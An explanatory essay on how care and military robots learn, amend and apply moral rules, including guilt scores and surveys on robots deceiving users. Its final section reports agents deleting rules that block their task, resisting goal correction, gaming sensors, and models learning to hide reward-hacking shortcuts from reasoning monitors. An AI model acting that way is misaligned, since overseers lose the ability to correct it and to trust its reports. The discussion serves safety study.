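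The reason-based agent couldn't wait because of how it defined a conflict between duties. It treated the duty to rescue as requiring the exact action its rescue network chose at each step, so pausing for even one step counted as a failure to rescue. Because rescue ranked first, the agent walked into the person on the bridge. The judge had taught it that "rescue comes before not pushing", but the simulation needed a rule closer to "rescue comes first if waiting would lead to a death".

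Dargasz defends the ranking by arguing that the judge didn't know how long a swimmer could stay afloat or how likely a collision was to push somebody in. That is reasonable, and the comparison agent had an unfair advantage because it had learned the details of this simulation. It even waited at the spot where the person was going to fall in. But the ranking also stayed the same when Dargasz changed the odds. In the following tests, all 1,000 runs began with the two duties in conflict, and a collision had a 50% chance of pushing the person off the bridge.

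| Chance of drowning at each step | Rescues in time | People pushed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 761 | 456 |
| 11% | 719 | 458 |
| 30% | 413 | 450 |

If waiting one step had been enough to clear the bridge, then by a rough calculation, at a 10% chance of drowning per step, the agent would have lost about 76 rescues, a tenth of its total, and avoided about 456 pushes, or six for each lost rescue. At 30%, it would have lost about 124 rescues and avoided 450 pushes, or fewer than four for each lost rescue. These estimates ignore the time the agent spends pulling out people it has pushed. In the original simulation, waiting would have lost no rescues. People could reasonably choose differently in each of these three situations, but a fixed ranking always gives the same answer. Dargasz suggests using expected outcomes to set priorities in future versions.

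The judge and the agent could agree on the rules and still disagree about what those rules required. The judge expected the agent to keep off the bridge while anyone was on it, but the agent had only learned not to push people. The judge kept objecting, but it cited a duty and a reason that the agent already had, so the objections changed nothing. A nurse would have the same problem with a robot that already has a rule to help people who have fallen but counts fetching a blanket as help.

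A correct rule can also make a robot useless if the robot learned its job without that rule. Another test had two bridges, and a person who never moved blocked the one on the shorter route. Dargasz first trained an agent to deliver parcels with the rule against pushing switched off, and it learned to take the shorter route. When she switched the rule on, the agent kept trying to cross the blocked bridge and delivered no parcels in 1,000 runs. An agent trained with the rule on used the other bridge and delivered all 1,000. A hospital that changes a rule may therefore have to retrain the robot before sending it back to the ward.

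### GRACE

Several of the same researchers have since developed the method into a larger architecture, GRACE, which can enclose almost any AI agent, including one based on a language model. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A moral module uses the ranked reasons to work out which types of action are permissible, a decision-making module chooses an action, and a guard blocks it if it doesn't match a permitted type. The judge, now called the moral advisor, may be a user, an overseer or a committee of experts.

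GRACE also checks whether the rules were at fault. When the advisor objects, the moral module looks up which types of action it had permitted. If it had permitted the wrong ones, it revises its reasons. If its guidance was right and the robot still misbehaved, it passes the objection to the parts that failed. Suppose the care robot already had a rule to go to people who have fallen, but its planner left it in the corridor. Rewriting the rule would not fix the planner and might damage a good rule.

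The main example is a hypothetical AI therapist with two rules. It must protect private information and follow the patient's wishes, and the second rule ranks higher. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private and he has expressed no wish, so only the privacy rule applies, and the therapist does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. GRACE adds a third rule, to report foreseeable danger, and ranks it above the privacy rule. The therapist may now disclose the patient's location.

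In the next case, the patient writes the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. The new rule outranks privacy but is not ranked against the patient's wishes, because the case the advisor criticised involved no such wish. GRACE therefore lets the decision-making module choose between reporting the danger and respecting the request. This is probably better than choosing at random, since the module can estimate how serious the danger is, but it gives the most difficult decision to the part of the system whose reasoning is hardest to inspect. The advisor could settle the matter with another objection, but perhaps only after the assistant had made the wrong choice.

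No one has yet measured how well this works with people. Jahn and colleagues mention two proof-of-concept implementations, one with reinforcement learning and one with language models. They plan to test how much the moral guidance reduces performance, how reliably the system follows its rules, and how well it can learn from real human overseers.

### Written rules that a language model amends

Learning from one mistake at a time is slow, and on a ward each mistake may injure someone. Google DeepMind has tried to find difficult cases in advance. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used AI models to write rules for robots in plain English and then amend them. They call each set of rules a constitution, and the model that controls the robot reads it before every decision.

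The process starts from ordinary images of homes and offices, recorded by robots and by people wearing cameras. A model proposes a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator makes the change. The first model then writes several contexts for the new image, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each context, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. The context matters because the same instruction, such as cutting the leg off a table with a chainsaw, may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dishes. Other questions come from hospital injury reports and written dilemmas.

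The model applies the constitution by checking whether an instruction would break a rule in the scene it is shown. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro flags this as a violation, cites the rule about fire hazards, and suggests turning off the stove first. A reviewer can therefore see which rule led to the decision and change that rule if the decision was wrong.

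Sermanet and colleagues measured how often the model's judgement matched people's votes on whether an instruction was undesirable. People labelled 1,140 of the 2,273 instructions in the test set. Automatic amendment raised agreement for one generated constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%, which reduced disagreements by 38%. The highest agreement with a generated constitution was 84.3%, better than with human-written constitutions or no constitution.

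The amended rules were an improvement, but even the best constitution led to the wrong answer about one time in six. These results date from early 2025, and newer models may benefit less from written rules because their judgement is already better. The method could amend rules without a robot first doing something wrong or anyone complaining. This is its main attraction for a hospital, which could revise a rule before any patient fell.

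The amendments tended to make constitutions more general, which helps in situations nobody thought of but leaves more to the judgement of the model that applies the rules. Sermanet and colleagues found that a long, very prescriptive constitution held up better when the underlying model was malicious or compromised. They don't recommend one constitution for every robot, because laws, cultures and workplaces differ.

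### Three ways to revise the bathroom rule

The hospital now has to decide what its robot should do the next time somebody falls in the bathroom. Suppose that the reviewers consider three versions of the rule:

- **Narrow:** Do not enter an occupied bathroom unless the occupant has fallen and is calling for help.
- **Broad:** Do not enter an occupied bathroom unless the occupant may need help.
- **Sound:** Do not enter an occupied bathroom unless there are signs of a fall, such as a thud or a cry, and the occupant either asks for help or does not answer within 15 seconds when the robot speaks through the door. Call a nurse as soon as there are signs of a fall.

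All three would have helped the man who fell, so to tell them apart, the reviewers need cases that differ from his in one or two facts.

| Case | What the robot should do | Old rule | Narrow | Broad | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man falls and calls for help | Enter | Stays out (wrong) | Enters | Enters | Enters |
| A woman falls and is knocked unconscious | Enter | Stays out (wrong) | Stays out (wrong) | Enters | Enters |
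| A man drops a shampoo bottle and says he is fine | Stay out | Stays out | Stays out | Enters (wrong) | Stays out |
| A woman lies quietly in the bath for half an hour | Stay out | Stays out | Stays out | Enters (wrong) | Stays out |

The narrow version fails when the woman is unconscious because its author copied a detail of the first accident (the man could call out) that had nothing to do with why he needed help. The broad version fails in the last two cases because almost anybody in a bathroom may need help. Reviewers can easily forget these two cases, since the old rule got them right and nobody complained. But if they tested only falls, the broad version would pass every test, and so would deleting the rule.

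A language model could suggest many more cases. One of DeepMind's questions is about how to mow a steep, slippery slope on a riding mower, and in a harder version, the mower has roll-over protection and good traction. The reviewers could vary the bathroom case similarly, for instance by adding a nurse who is already inside or a patient who is deaf. They should keep some of these cases from whoever drafts the rule, because someone who has seen the tests can easily write a rule that passes them.

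The sound version has costs too. Suppose that the ward's bathrooms produce 500 thuds a year, of which 10 are falls. Four of the people who fall can't call out, and 5% of the people who have merely dropped something don't answer the robot, perhaps because the shower is running. These numbers are invented, but they show the difference in scale:

| Version | Falls the robot responds to | Needless entries after a thud |
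|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 6 of 10 | 0 |
| Broad | 10 of 10 | 490 |
| Sound | 10 of 10 | About 25 |

The robot would walk in on somebody unnecessarily about twice a month. If patients found that unacceptable, the hospital could make it wait 30 seconds instead of 15, but unconscious people would then get help more slowly. The waiting time is a control parameter, so a feedback rule could adjust it, but only after somebody has written the exception that contains it.

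One case remains difficult even for the sound version. A man falls, and when the robot asks if he is all right, he tells it to keep out. He may be embarrassed and unhurt, or he may be confused and have a broken hip. The robot stays outside and lets the nurse it has called decide what to do, which works if a nurse is available. If nobody is available at night, the robot has the same conflict as the AI therapist whose patient asked it not to intervene. The hospital should decide in advance which duty comes first, and may want to decide differently for patients with dementia.

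The sound version adds a duty to call a nurse, but it also loosens the old prohibition, as any exception does. If the old rule blocks an action whenever P is true, and E is the exception, the new rule blocks it only when P is true and E is false. The new rule never blocks the action in more situations than the old one did, and it blocks it in fewer if the exception ever applies. The AI therapist's new rule loosened its duty of confidentiality in the same way, and the ranking that the judge taught the agent on the bridge loosened its duty not to push people.

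When a robot has hurt somebody by acting, as with the bruise, the remedy is often to tighten the rules with a new prohibition. If a rule stopped it from helping, the remedy is usually an exception. Care robots will need many exceptions, because their job is to help and nobody can foresee every situation in which a sensible prohibition will prevent that. Loosening a rule is riskier than tightening it, so it needs stricter limits and more careful approval. But if the hospital allowed only new prohibitions, as in Arkin's design, the robot would still stand in the corridor instead of helping the next time somebody fell.

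## Other moral emotions, and whether a guilt score is guilt

The methods that let a robot learn or amend its rules do not use emotions. After the Army project, however, Arkin's group planned to add empathy, compassion and other moral emotions to its robots, first to help people with Parkinson's disease and later to help a robot choose between moral theories. The designs that followed rely mostly on fixed rules and survey answers.

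### A robot between patient and caregiver

Parkinson's disease weakens a person's control of the facial muscles and can leave the face blank, which doctors call facial masking. Caregivers tend to read the blank face as coldness or apathy, even when the patient describes his feelings accurately. Arkin, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen treat this as a loss of dignity in *Preserving Dignity in Patient Caregiver Relationships Using Moral Emotions and Robots*. They proposed a robot that would sit in on conversations between patient and caregiver. In *Ameliorating Patient-Caregiver Stigma in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease using Robot co-Mediators*, Arkin adds that the robot should watch for a mismatch between the emotional states that the two people perceive.

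The group planned to give the robot an empathy score, calculated with the guilt formula, a(β − θ), but with appraisals of the situation and of the other person in place of the kinds of harm. A high empathy score would change the robot's posture, its distance from people and what it says, whereas a high guilt score only takes options away.

The two scores also need different evidence, because guilt depends on what the robot did and empathy on what somebody else feels. A robot that reads feelings from faces would do worst with these patients, so it would have to rely on what they said or on information it already had about them.

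The group worked out its governor for this setting in more detail. The military governor makes one decision, whether to permit fire. A mediator has to do something when a conversation goes wrong, so Shim and Arkin, in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, replaced the constraints with if-then rules. Each rule has an extra field that names the response it triggers. They took six rules from clinical manuals:

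| Rule | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| No yelling | The patient's voice stays a set margin above its average for a set time |
| No foul language | The patient's foul words exceed a set number |
| No interrupting | The patient talks over the caregiver and says more than "uh-huh" |
| No withdrawal | The patient stays silent for longer than a set time |
| Stay for the session | The patient's seat is empty for longer than a set time |
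| Safety first | Patient or caregiver is in a risky situation that somebody encoded in advance |

The thresholds can fail because the robot measures the patient's average volume in the first few minutes. A patient who arrives angry can then shout for the rest of the session without triggering the first rule.

More seriously, only the safety rule covers the caregiver. A caregiver could shout, swear and talk over a patient who is slow to answer, and the robot would do nothing. This omission is odd in a project that began with caregivers misjudging patients, and it is probably there because the manuals advise therapists on handling difficult patients. The rule about staying in the seat also fits badly with the project's account of dignity, which includes autonomy, since a patient who walks out of therapy may be exercising autonomy by doing so.

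According to Shim's project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, the group simulated interventions with a humanoid robot, showed videos of them to people aged 60 or older, and asked whether the robot had responded appropriately. Such interviews can improve the rules, but they can't show whether caregivers come to judge patients more accurately.

### Letting an emotion choose the moral theory

The other project gave emotions a much larger role. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a plan for a robot that would consult three moral theories and use moral emotions and context to choose which one to follow. Utilitarianism requires the action with the best overall consequences. Kant's ethics imposes duties, such as not lying, that hold regardless of the consequences. W. D. Ross's theory has several duties, each of which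 can be outweighed by another in a particular case.

In one of their test cases, an older man learning to sort his pills makes mistakes and gets frustrated. The robot could keep him going with false praise. A Kantian would forbid the lie. A utilitarian might allow it if it kept him training and didn't lead him to take the wrong pills, and a follower of Ross would weigh honesty against the duty to help him.

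The plan is unclear about whose emotions count. In some passages the robot's emotional state selects the theory, and in others the emotions of the people involved do. Either way, neither a utilitarian nor a Kantian would accept the man's frustration as a reason to switch to the other's theory. The utilitarian has already counted it as a consequence, and the Kantian thinks it can't justify a lie. Since the theories disagree in just the cases where the robot needs help, the emotion would in effect make the decision. Ross's theory already weighs competing duties case by case, which is roughly what the switch was meant to do.

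The design that Chen, Arkin and colleagues, in *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, later described is much simpler:

1. Designers choose the moral framework in advance. The options are ordinary people's views ("folk morality"), utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care and virtue ethics. Ross is no longer among them.
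2. The robot classifies the user's performance as acceptable or poor, and the user's mood as calm or frustrated.
3. It retrieves the stored case that best matches this situation. With two yes-or-no inputs, there are only four possible situations.
4. The case contains the probabilities of deceiving and of telling the truth, which come from survey answers. The robot picks one at random according to these odds and performs a matching gesture, such as a "happy motion".

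The only emotion in the design is the user's frustration, which affects the robot's choice of action but not its choice of theory. Chen and colleagues plan tests on physical robots and list moral emotions as a future extension. Another paper from the project, *Informing a Robot Ethics Architecture through Folk and Expert Morality*, says that a robot "may one day" choose a framework based on the features of a situation.

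For their experiments in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) surveyed 100 laypeople and 22 ethics experts on whether it was acceptable to deceive an older adult sorting pills or a child playing the board game Connect Four. The experts answered once for each formal theory. The table gives p-values for the difference between the two scenarios. A low value means chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference.

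| Framework | One mistake each | Half the pills wrong, five games lost in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Folk morality | 0.055 | below 0.001 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.219 | 0.002 |
| Kantian ethics | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| Social justice theory | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Ethics of care | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.125 | 0.008 |

All the significant differences showed less tolerance for deception about pills. If the theories mostly agree, the robot gains little from switching between them, at least in these scenarios. The expert results also depend on very few people. The p-value of 0.031 for the ethics of care equals 2 × (1/2)⁶, which is what the exact test gives if only six experts answered the two scenarios differently and all six differed in the same direction.

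*To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, by Cruz, Chen and colleagues, reports three more surveys that the group ran in 2023. The first described a human deceiver (86 respondents), the second described a robot (82), and the third added videos of the robot (78). For pill sorting, 76% of answers opposed deception by a human, 86% by the robot described in text, and 77% by the robot on video. For the board game, between 50.8% and 60.2% of answers accepted deception by the robot. Each person answered several questions about pills, so these percentages are shares of answers rather than of people, but the majority against lying about pills is too large to be in doubt.

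Choosing at random would sometimes make the robot lie to the man about his pills, although most people think it should never do so. If its stored case used the text survey, in which 14% of answers accepted deception, it would lie about one time in seven. Over 20 rounds of feedback, the chance of at least one lie would be 95%. Following the majority would avoid this without extra data.

The surveys also give little evidence that emotion was the deciding factor. When respondents explained their answers about pill sorting, only one person across all three surveys mentioned the learner's calm, and nobody mentioned frustration. The most common reason for opposing deception was that a mistake with pills could be fatal. Mood may still have had some effect, since people don't always know what influences them. But the level of risk seems a better input for such a robot than the user's mood.

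### When guilt spreads among competing agents

Evolutionary game theory offers a different reason to build guilt into machines. It studies which strategies spread when agents copy others that do well. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) simulates agents that play the prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds at a time. In one version, a cooperator gives up 1 point each round and its partner receives 2. Two cooperators each gain 1 point per round, and two defectors gain nothing. When a defector plays a cooperator, the defector gains 2 points and the cooperator loses 1.

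An agent's guilt level rises by 1 each time it defects. When the level reaches the agent's threshold, the agent has to lower it, which reduces its payoff by γ for each point. The model has only two thresholds, one that the agent reaches with its first defection and one that it never reaches.

Guilt comes in two forms. An agent with non-social guilt loses γ from its payoff after defecting, whatever its partner is like. An agent with social guilt loses γ only if its partner also shows guilt for its own defections, and finding this out takes a further γₛ from its payoff. With each form, some agents switch to cooperation after losing γ and others keep defecting. These four strategies, plus always cooperating and always defecting without guilt, make six.

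The table below shows the payoffs under these rules when γ = 2 and γₛ = 0.1. All the guilty agents in the table defect in the first round and switch to cooperation after they take the guilt penalty.

| Pair | First agent's total | Second agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| Social guilt, social guilt | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Non-social guilt, non-social guilt | 7 | 7 |
| Social guilt, guilt-free defector | −1 | 0 |
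| Non-social guilt, guilt-free defector | −11 | 18 |
| Guilt-free defector, guilt-free defector | 0 | 0 |

An agent with non-social guilt does well with partners of the same type but very badly against a guilt-free defector, which exploits it for nine rounds after it stops defecting. An agent with social guilt avoids this because it sees no guilt in its partner and keeps defecting.

For social guilt to have the advantage over guilt-free defectors, Cimpeanu and colleagues derive the condition

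γ + (Ω + 1)γₛ < (Ω − 1)(b − c)

where Ω is the number of rounds, b is the benefit of cooperation to the partner and c is its cost. With the numbers above, this becomes γ + 11γₛ < 9. Guilt must also cost more than cooperation does (here, slightly more than 1 point), or agents that pay for their guilt and keep defecting will do better.

Even then, non-social guilt can displace social guilt, because non-social agents don't lose payoff by watching their partners. Guilt-free defectors then exploit the non-social agents, and social guilt can displace the defectors. In a population of 100 agents that all met each other, cooperation peaked when γ was about equal to c, provided γₛ was small, and non-social guilt never became established.

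Guilt did better when agents met only their neighbours. On a grid of 900 agents, the set-up that Science News described, social guilt dominated when γ was between about 1 and 8 and γₛ was 0 or 0.1. Some non-social guilt also survived on the grid. It became common in networks of 1,000 agents with a few highly connected hubs when the benefit of cooperation was 4, because cooperative agents in clusters protected each other from defectors. The journal version, *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2025), reports the same advantage for networks.

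Emotion Researcher's *Guilt, Games, and Evolution* concludes from models of this kind only that guilt can benefit an individual if certain conditions hold. A hospital's own care robots don't meet those conditions, since they don't compete for points or copy successful neighbours, and their designers can program them to cooperate. The model would fit better if robots from rival delivery companies shared the hospital's lifts and each company copied whichever software got robots through fastest.

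A trait that spreads in a population can still be ethically bad. For example, a care robot with social guilt would register guilt for bruising a patient only if the patient had also done something wrong and shown guilt for it.

### Whether the word fits

Cimpeanu and colleagues, drawing on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, describe human guilt as a judgement about one's own earlier judgement. The guilty person thought the act was right at the time and no longer does. Guilt also motivates people to repair the harm.

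By that standard, Arkin's guilt score isn't guilt. After the first strike, the helicopter has no bombs, but its constraint set, damage estimator and criteria for a legitimate target are unchanged. It has not revised its judgement of the strike or tried to help the survivors, and the dead civilians enter the calculation only as a number.

The philosopher Zac Cogley's essay in The Gradient sets a lower standard for "machine guilt". The robot must represent that it did wrong, represent how serious the wrong was, and use both to change which actions it evaluates as right. It doesn't have to feel anything. Arkin's adaptor meets the first two requirements but not the third, because it disables weapons without changing how the robot evaluates actions. Baum and colleagues' agent revises its rules after an objection, but it has no measure of how serious the wrong was. It arguably comes closer to guilt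 than the adaptor does, although its designers don't use the word.

The natural defence of Arkin's group is that "guilt" only names a variable, and much of the group's wording supports this. The group writes of an "artificial emotion of guilt" in the Parkinson's paper and a "simulated emotional" state in the 2019 plan. In an interview with Robohub, Arkin defined an ethical robot as one that can comply with human ethical and social norms, a definition that doesn't require an inner life.

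But both papers also say that the formula gives the amount of empathy a robot "should experience". To justify using emotions, they cite research on people suggesting that emotional input is essential to rational behaviour. That research supports the guilt score only if the score does some of what emotions do in people, and a rule that turns off weapons above a threshold does very little of that. If guilt is just a name, the group can't use this research to justify including it.

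The name "guilt" may also mislead people about what the robot is. In the Parkinson's paper, Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that artificial emotions are designed to encourage attachment to machines and can detach users from reality, with harmful effects if nobody limits them. According to Cruz and colleagues, Amanda and Noel Sharkey take the stricter view that deception by a robot is never acceptable, partly because of its effects on society. A robot that leads a family to believe it feels remorse would seem to be deceiving them.

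Another worry is that people will blame the machine instead of whoever deployed it, which they may do even if nobody uses the word "guilt". Cogley describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game and wrongly told players that they had lost. 65% of the players held the robot at least partly accountable, while nobody held a vending machine accountable at all. The experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, but 71% of players thought it was acting on its own. A player could blame both the robot and its makers, so the result doesn't show that blame moved away from people. But it does suggest that if a hospital's robot talked about its guilt, many patients would be ready to take it literally.

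### Could a robot deserve punishment?

Cogley goes further and argues that punishing some future robots would be fitting. He is answering the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers trying to surrender. Sparrow thinks nobody could fairly be punished, because the programmers had warned of the risk, the commander didn't choose the target, and a machine can't suffer. He concludes that using such weapons is unjust, because we owe it even to our enemies that someone accepts responsibility for their deaths. Andreas Matthias had raised a similar worry about machines that learn.

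Cogley's reply has five main steps:

1. Robots that work among people will make mistakes that no fixed program can anticipate. They therefore have to learn from people's blame, which takes machine guilt.
2. Engineers will eventually be able to build such robots.
3. An agent deserves blame if it does wrong and can acknowledge the wrong and change. These robots could do so within their own field of work.
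4. The usual reasons for punishing people, such as deterrence, moral education, expressing condemnation and restoring trust, apply to these robots too.
5. It doesn't matter that the robots can't suffer, because suffering is only a means to these ends.

The argument for the first step shows that a robot needs correction, but not that it needs blame. A nurse who says "hold him more gently next time" gives the robot as much information as one who is angry with it.

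Cogley presents the second step as a research challenge and cites AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as evidence that machines can learn which features of a situation matter. Learning from moral criticism is a different skill, but Baum and colleagues' agent already has a simple version of it.

The standard in the third step is easy to meet. A program could print "I was wrong" and lower its maximum grip force, which looks like acknowledgement and change, but few people would think it deserved blame. Cogley would presumably answer that his robots choose their actions based on beliefs and values they have formed themselves. In that case, the argument depends mostly on these abilities, and machine guilt adds only a way to respond.

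The fourth step is harder to justify when a robot has copies. If a hospital destroys one robot for injuring a patient but keeps 40 others with the same software, the others are just as dangerous as before, and nobody has been given a reason to trust them. Retraining all 41 would help, but that would be maintenance rather than punishment. Cogley observes that designers could have robots revise their views as soon as people tell them they did wrong, without punishment. That would achieve the educational purpose of punishment, and probably deterrence too, so the main purpose left would be to express condemnation.

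Cogley and Sparrow disagree mainly about the last step. Sparrow thinks punishment has to involve suffering that would trouble us if the accused were innocent. Cogley accepts that what we do to a robot may not strictly count as punishment, so he uses "punishment*" to mean disabling or destroying it in a way that condemns what it did. He suspects that people who want more than this want to see someone hurt, which he considers a bad reason.

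That seems hasty. A bereaved family may take no pleasure in the wrongdoer's pain and still want the wrongdoer to lose something, because the loss shows that the death mattered. When somebody scraps the robot, its owner loses an expensive machine but the robot loses nothing. Scrapping it may well mean something to the family, but then the owner has accepted responsibility, which is what Sparrow wanted a person to do.

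Cogley says that programmers and commanders who acted wrongly would still deserve punishment, and that his argument doesn't apply to today's automatic weapons or their near successors. The argument therefore gives no reason to blame a robot with Arkin's adaptor.

### What the emotional name adds

If Arkin's group had called the score "harm points", the helicopter would still have lost the use of its bombs and flown on to the second zone. So any benefit of calling it "guilt" must come from the word's effect on designers or on the people around the robot.

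An emotional name can suggest features to designers. An engineer who took the comparison with human guilt seriously might have added some form of repair, such as having the robot call for medical help after the strike.

Calling the score "penalty points" instead of "guilt" might have led to a better design, because the name would have suggested different features. Many countries give drivers penalty points for offences. The points usually expire, the record shows which offence each one was for, and the driver can appeal. The adaptor has a single total that never falls during a mission and doesn't show which act raised it.

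The effect on other people is harder to predict. In their 2019 plan, Arkin and colleagues cite work by de Melo and others in which people could recognise moral emotions in robot-like avatars, and the emotions improved the interaction. But experiments on people by Julle-Daniere, Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that showing guilt can also provoke punishment. The researchers made one member of a pair feel guilty, told the partner about the wrongdoing, and then had them split a joint reward. Guilty people tried to make up for what they had done, but partners who saw signs of guilt tended to punish them, and close friends did so more than acquaintances. If this carried over to robots, patients who were fond of a robot might respond more harshly to its apology than other patients would.

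Researchers could test the effect of a robot saying it feels bad by changing only its words and keeping its behaviour the same. After bruising a patient, the robot could tell one group "I gripped your arm too hard, so I have stopped lifting and called a nurse", and add "I feel terrible about it" for a second group. Researchers could then measure how much each group trusts the robot, whom they blame, and whether they notice if it grips too hard again.

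Until there is a good reason to do otherwise, the factual message is the better choice because it truthfully admits the mistake and tells the patient what has changed. The extra sentence is false, and Cruz and colleagues note that in most studies, people who learned that a robot had deceived them trusted it less and were less willing to deal with it again.

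## What can go wrong when a robot changes its own moral rules

A care robot that can remove lifting from its list of permitted actions after it bruises a patient may also be able to make bad changes to its rules. It might delete a useful prohibition, learn to keep violations out of the log, or adopt a bad rule on a visitor's advice. The evidence about such failures comes from theorems, language models and one small robot experiment. There seem to be no documented cases in working care robots, so nobody can say how often these failures would happen.

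### Deleting the rule that blocks the task

Suppose a care robot scores one point for every patient it lifts. A rule forbids lifting people with fragile skin, so each day the robot lifts 16 patients and leaves four to the nurses. If the robot can edit its rules, it can delete this rule, lift all 20 patients and score four more points a day.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when an agent has a reason to change itself. At each step, their agent chooses an ordinary action and also the policy or goal that it will have at the next step. A policy determines what the agent does in every situation. A goal gives each step a value between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises the expected total, with later steps discounted by a factor γ (a number between 0 and 1). The paper compares three kinds of agent:

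| Kind of agent | Which goal it uses to judge the future | How it expects to act after changing itself | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have by then | As before (the result is the same if it foresees the change) | Gives itself a goal that anything satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | As before | May change itself at random, because it foresees no difference |
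| Realistic | Its present goal | As the changed version would | Makes only harmless changes |

One example is a chess program that earns reward for winning. It finds a bug in the text interface that lets it replace its goal with the constant 1. A hedonistic program uses the bug, because every future step then has the highest possible value whether or not it wins. A realistic program predicts that it would then have no reason to play well. It judges that future by the games it would lose, so it leaves its goal alone.

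The proof for realistic agents works one step at a time. Suppose the agent's present policy is the best one by its original goal. Switching to a policy that did worse in some situation it might face would lower its expected total, and keeping the present policy would not, so the agent never makes such a switch. The same argument applies at the next step. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

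This result relies on strong assumptions. The agent must always choose the action that best serves its goal, and it must know how each change would affect its later behaviour. Its goal and its beliefs about the world must not depend on the changes. Real robots plan imperfectly and seldom have an accurate model of their own software.

A robot with an ethical governor has a more basic problem, because the theorem protects only what is in the robot's goal, and the governor's rules are outside it. The care robot's goal counts only lifts, so even a perfectly realistic robot would delete the rule to score 20 points instead of 16. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the agent starts with the best policy for its goal, since the governor is meant to stop the robot from following that policy.

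Designers could add a penalty for the harm to the robot's goal. Suppose each bruise subtracts 5 points, the robot would bruise 30% of the patients with fragile skin, and nobody else bruises. Deleting the rule now gives 20 − (4 × 0.30 × 5) = 14 points, so the robot keeps the rule. But if the penalty is only 3 points per bruise, deleting the rule gives 16.4 points, and the robot again deletes it. A safer approach is to store the rules where the robot's planner can't change them.

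Goal preservation also makes ethical adaptation harder. Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers specify the goal wrongly and later try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. If its goal is supposed to change as it learns, it has a reason to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. Such an agent would have a reason to switch off an adaptor that revises the robot's standards after a mistake.

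Few robots today plan changes to their own code. Ordinary learning algorithms don't count as self-modification in this model because they follow a fixed learning rule, so the theorem doesn't cover a feedback rule that adjusts a grip limit. The theorem also doesn't cover tampering with evidence. For example, the chess program might keep its goal but alter the board so that it appears to be winning.

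### Hiding the violation

A robot that learns from penalties can reduce them by behaving better or by making its violations harder to see. The clearest recent evidence of the second comes from a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Developers can read this reasoning for signs that the model is trying to score well without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with a software test.

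*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that features of the model's answers associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during a small training run that was not part of any released model. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused it to stop mentioning them in the first run.

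The problem had probably grown, although a count of shortcut-related terms alone would have suggested that it had shrunk by more than half. If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. The number that it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had already reported that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" left most of its misbehaviour in place and taught it to hide its intent.

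A robot that learns from penalties may learn to avoid the penalty without avoiding the harm. Suppose a hospital penalises a care robot for every pressure spike in its gripper's log. The robot could learn a gentler hold, or it could learn to press with the edge of the gripper, where there is no sensor. Both would reduce the penalty equally. If the hospital penalised complaints instead, the robot could reduce the penalty by being gentle only with patients who are able to complain. Arkin's adaptor does not have this problem, because its guilt score switches weapons off and never trains the controller.

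One safeguard is to keep some of the evidence out of training. Google says that its monitors help it repair flawed training tasks, but that it avoids using their output as a training signal, in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. A hospital could similarly let the robot learn from its pressure log, but not from a nurse's skin checks of randomly chosen patients. If the bruising rate estimated from the log is 2% and the nurse finds 10%, something is wrong with the log or with what the robot has learned. The drawback is that the robot can't learn directly from the most reliable evidence about its behaviour.

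This separation may also fail. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers gave a model tasks that it could complete only by cheating. They penalised it for mentioning the cheat in its final output, and it began to mention the cheat less often in its reasoning too, although the penalty never applied there. Those were toy tasks, but a robot that learns to keep bruises out of one record might also stop reporting them in another.

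Developers can also train a system to admit what it does. Siegel and Turpin, in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe training language models to say when a hint in the question has influenced their answer. The models still took shortcuts, but they nearly always admitted it. A robot's designer might deduct 1 point for a bruise that the robot reports and 10 for one that it hides and a nurse later finds. On average, the robot would lose fewer points by reporting only if nurses found more than one in ten hidden bruises, so the method depends on regular checks.

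### False and malicious criticism

A robot that learns from criticism can learn the wrong thing from a mistaken critic. In Baum and colleagues' method, one objection is enough to create a new rule, which the robot then ranks above every rule it was following at the time.

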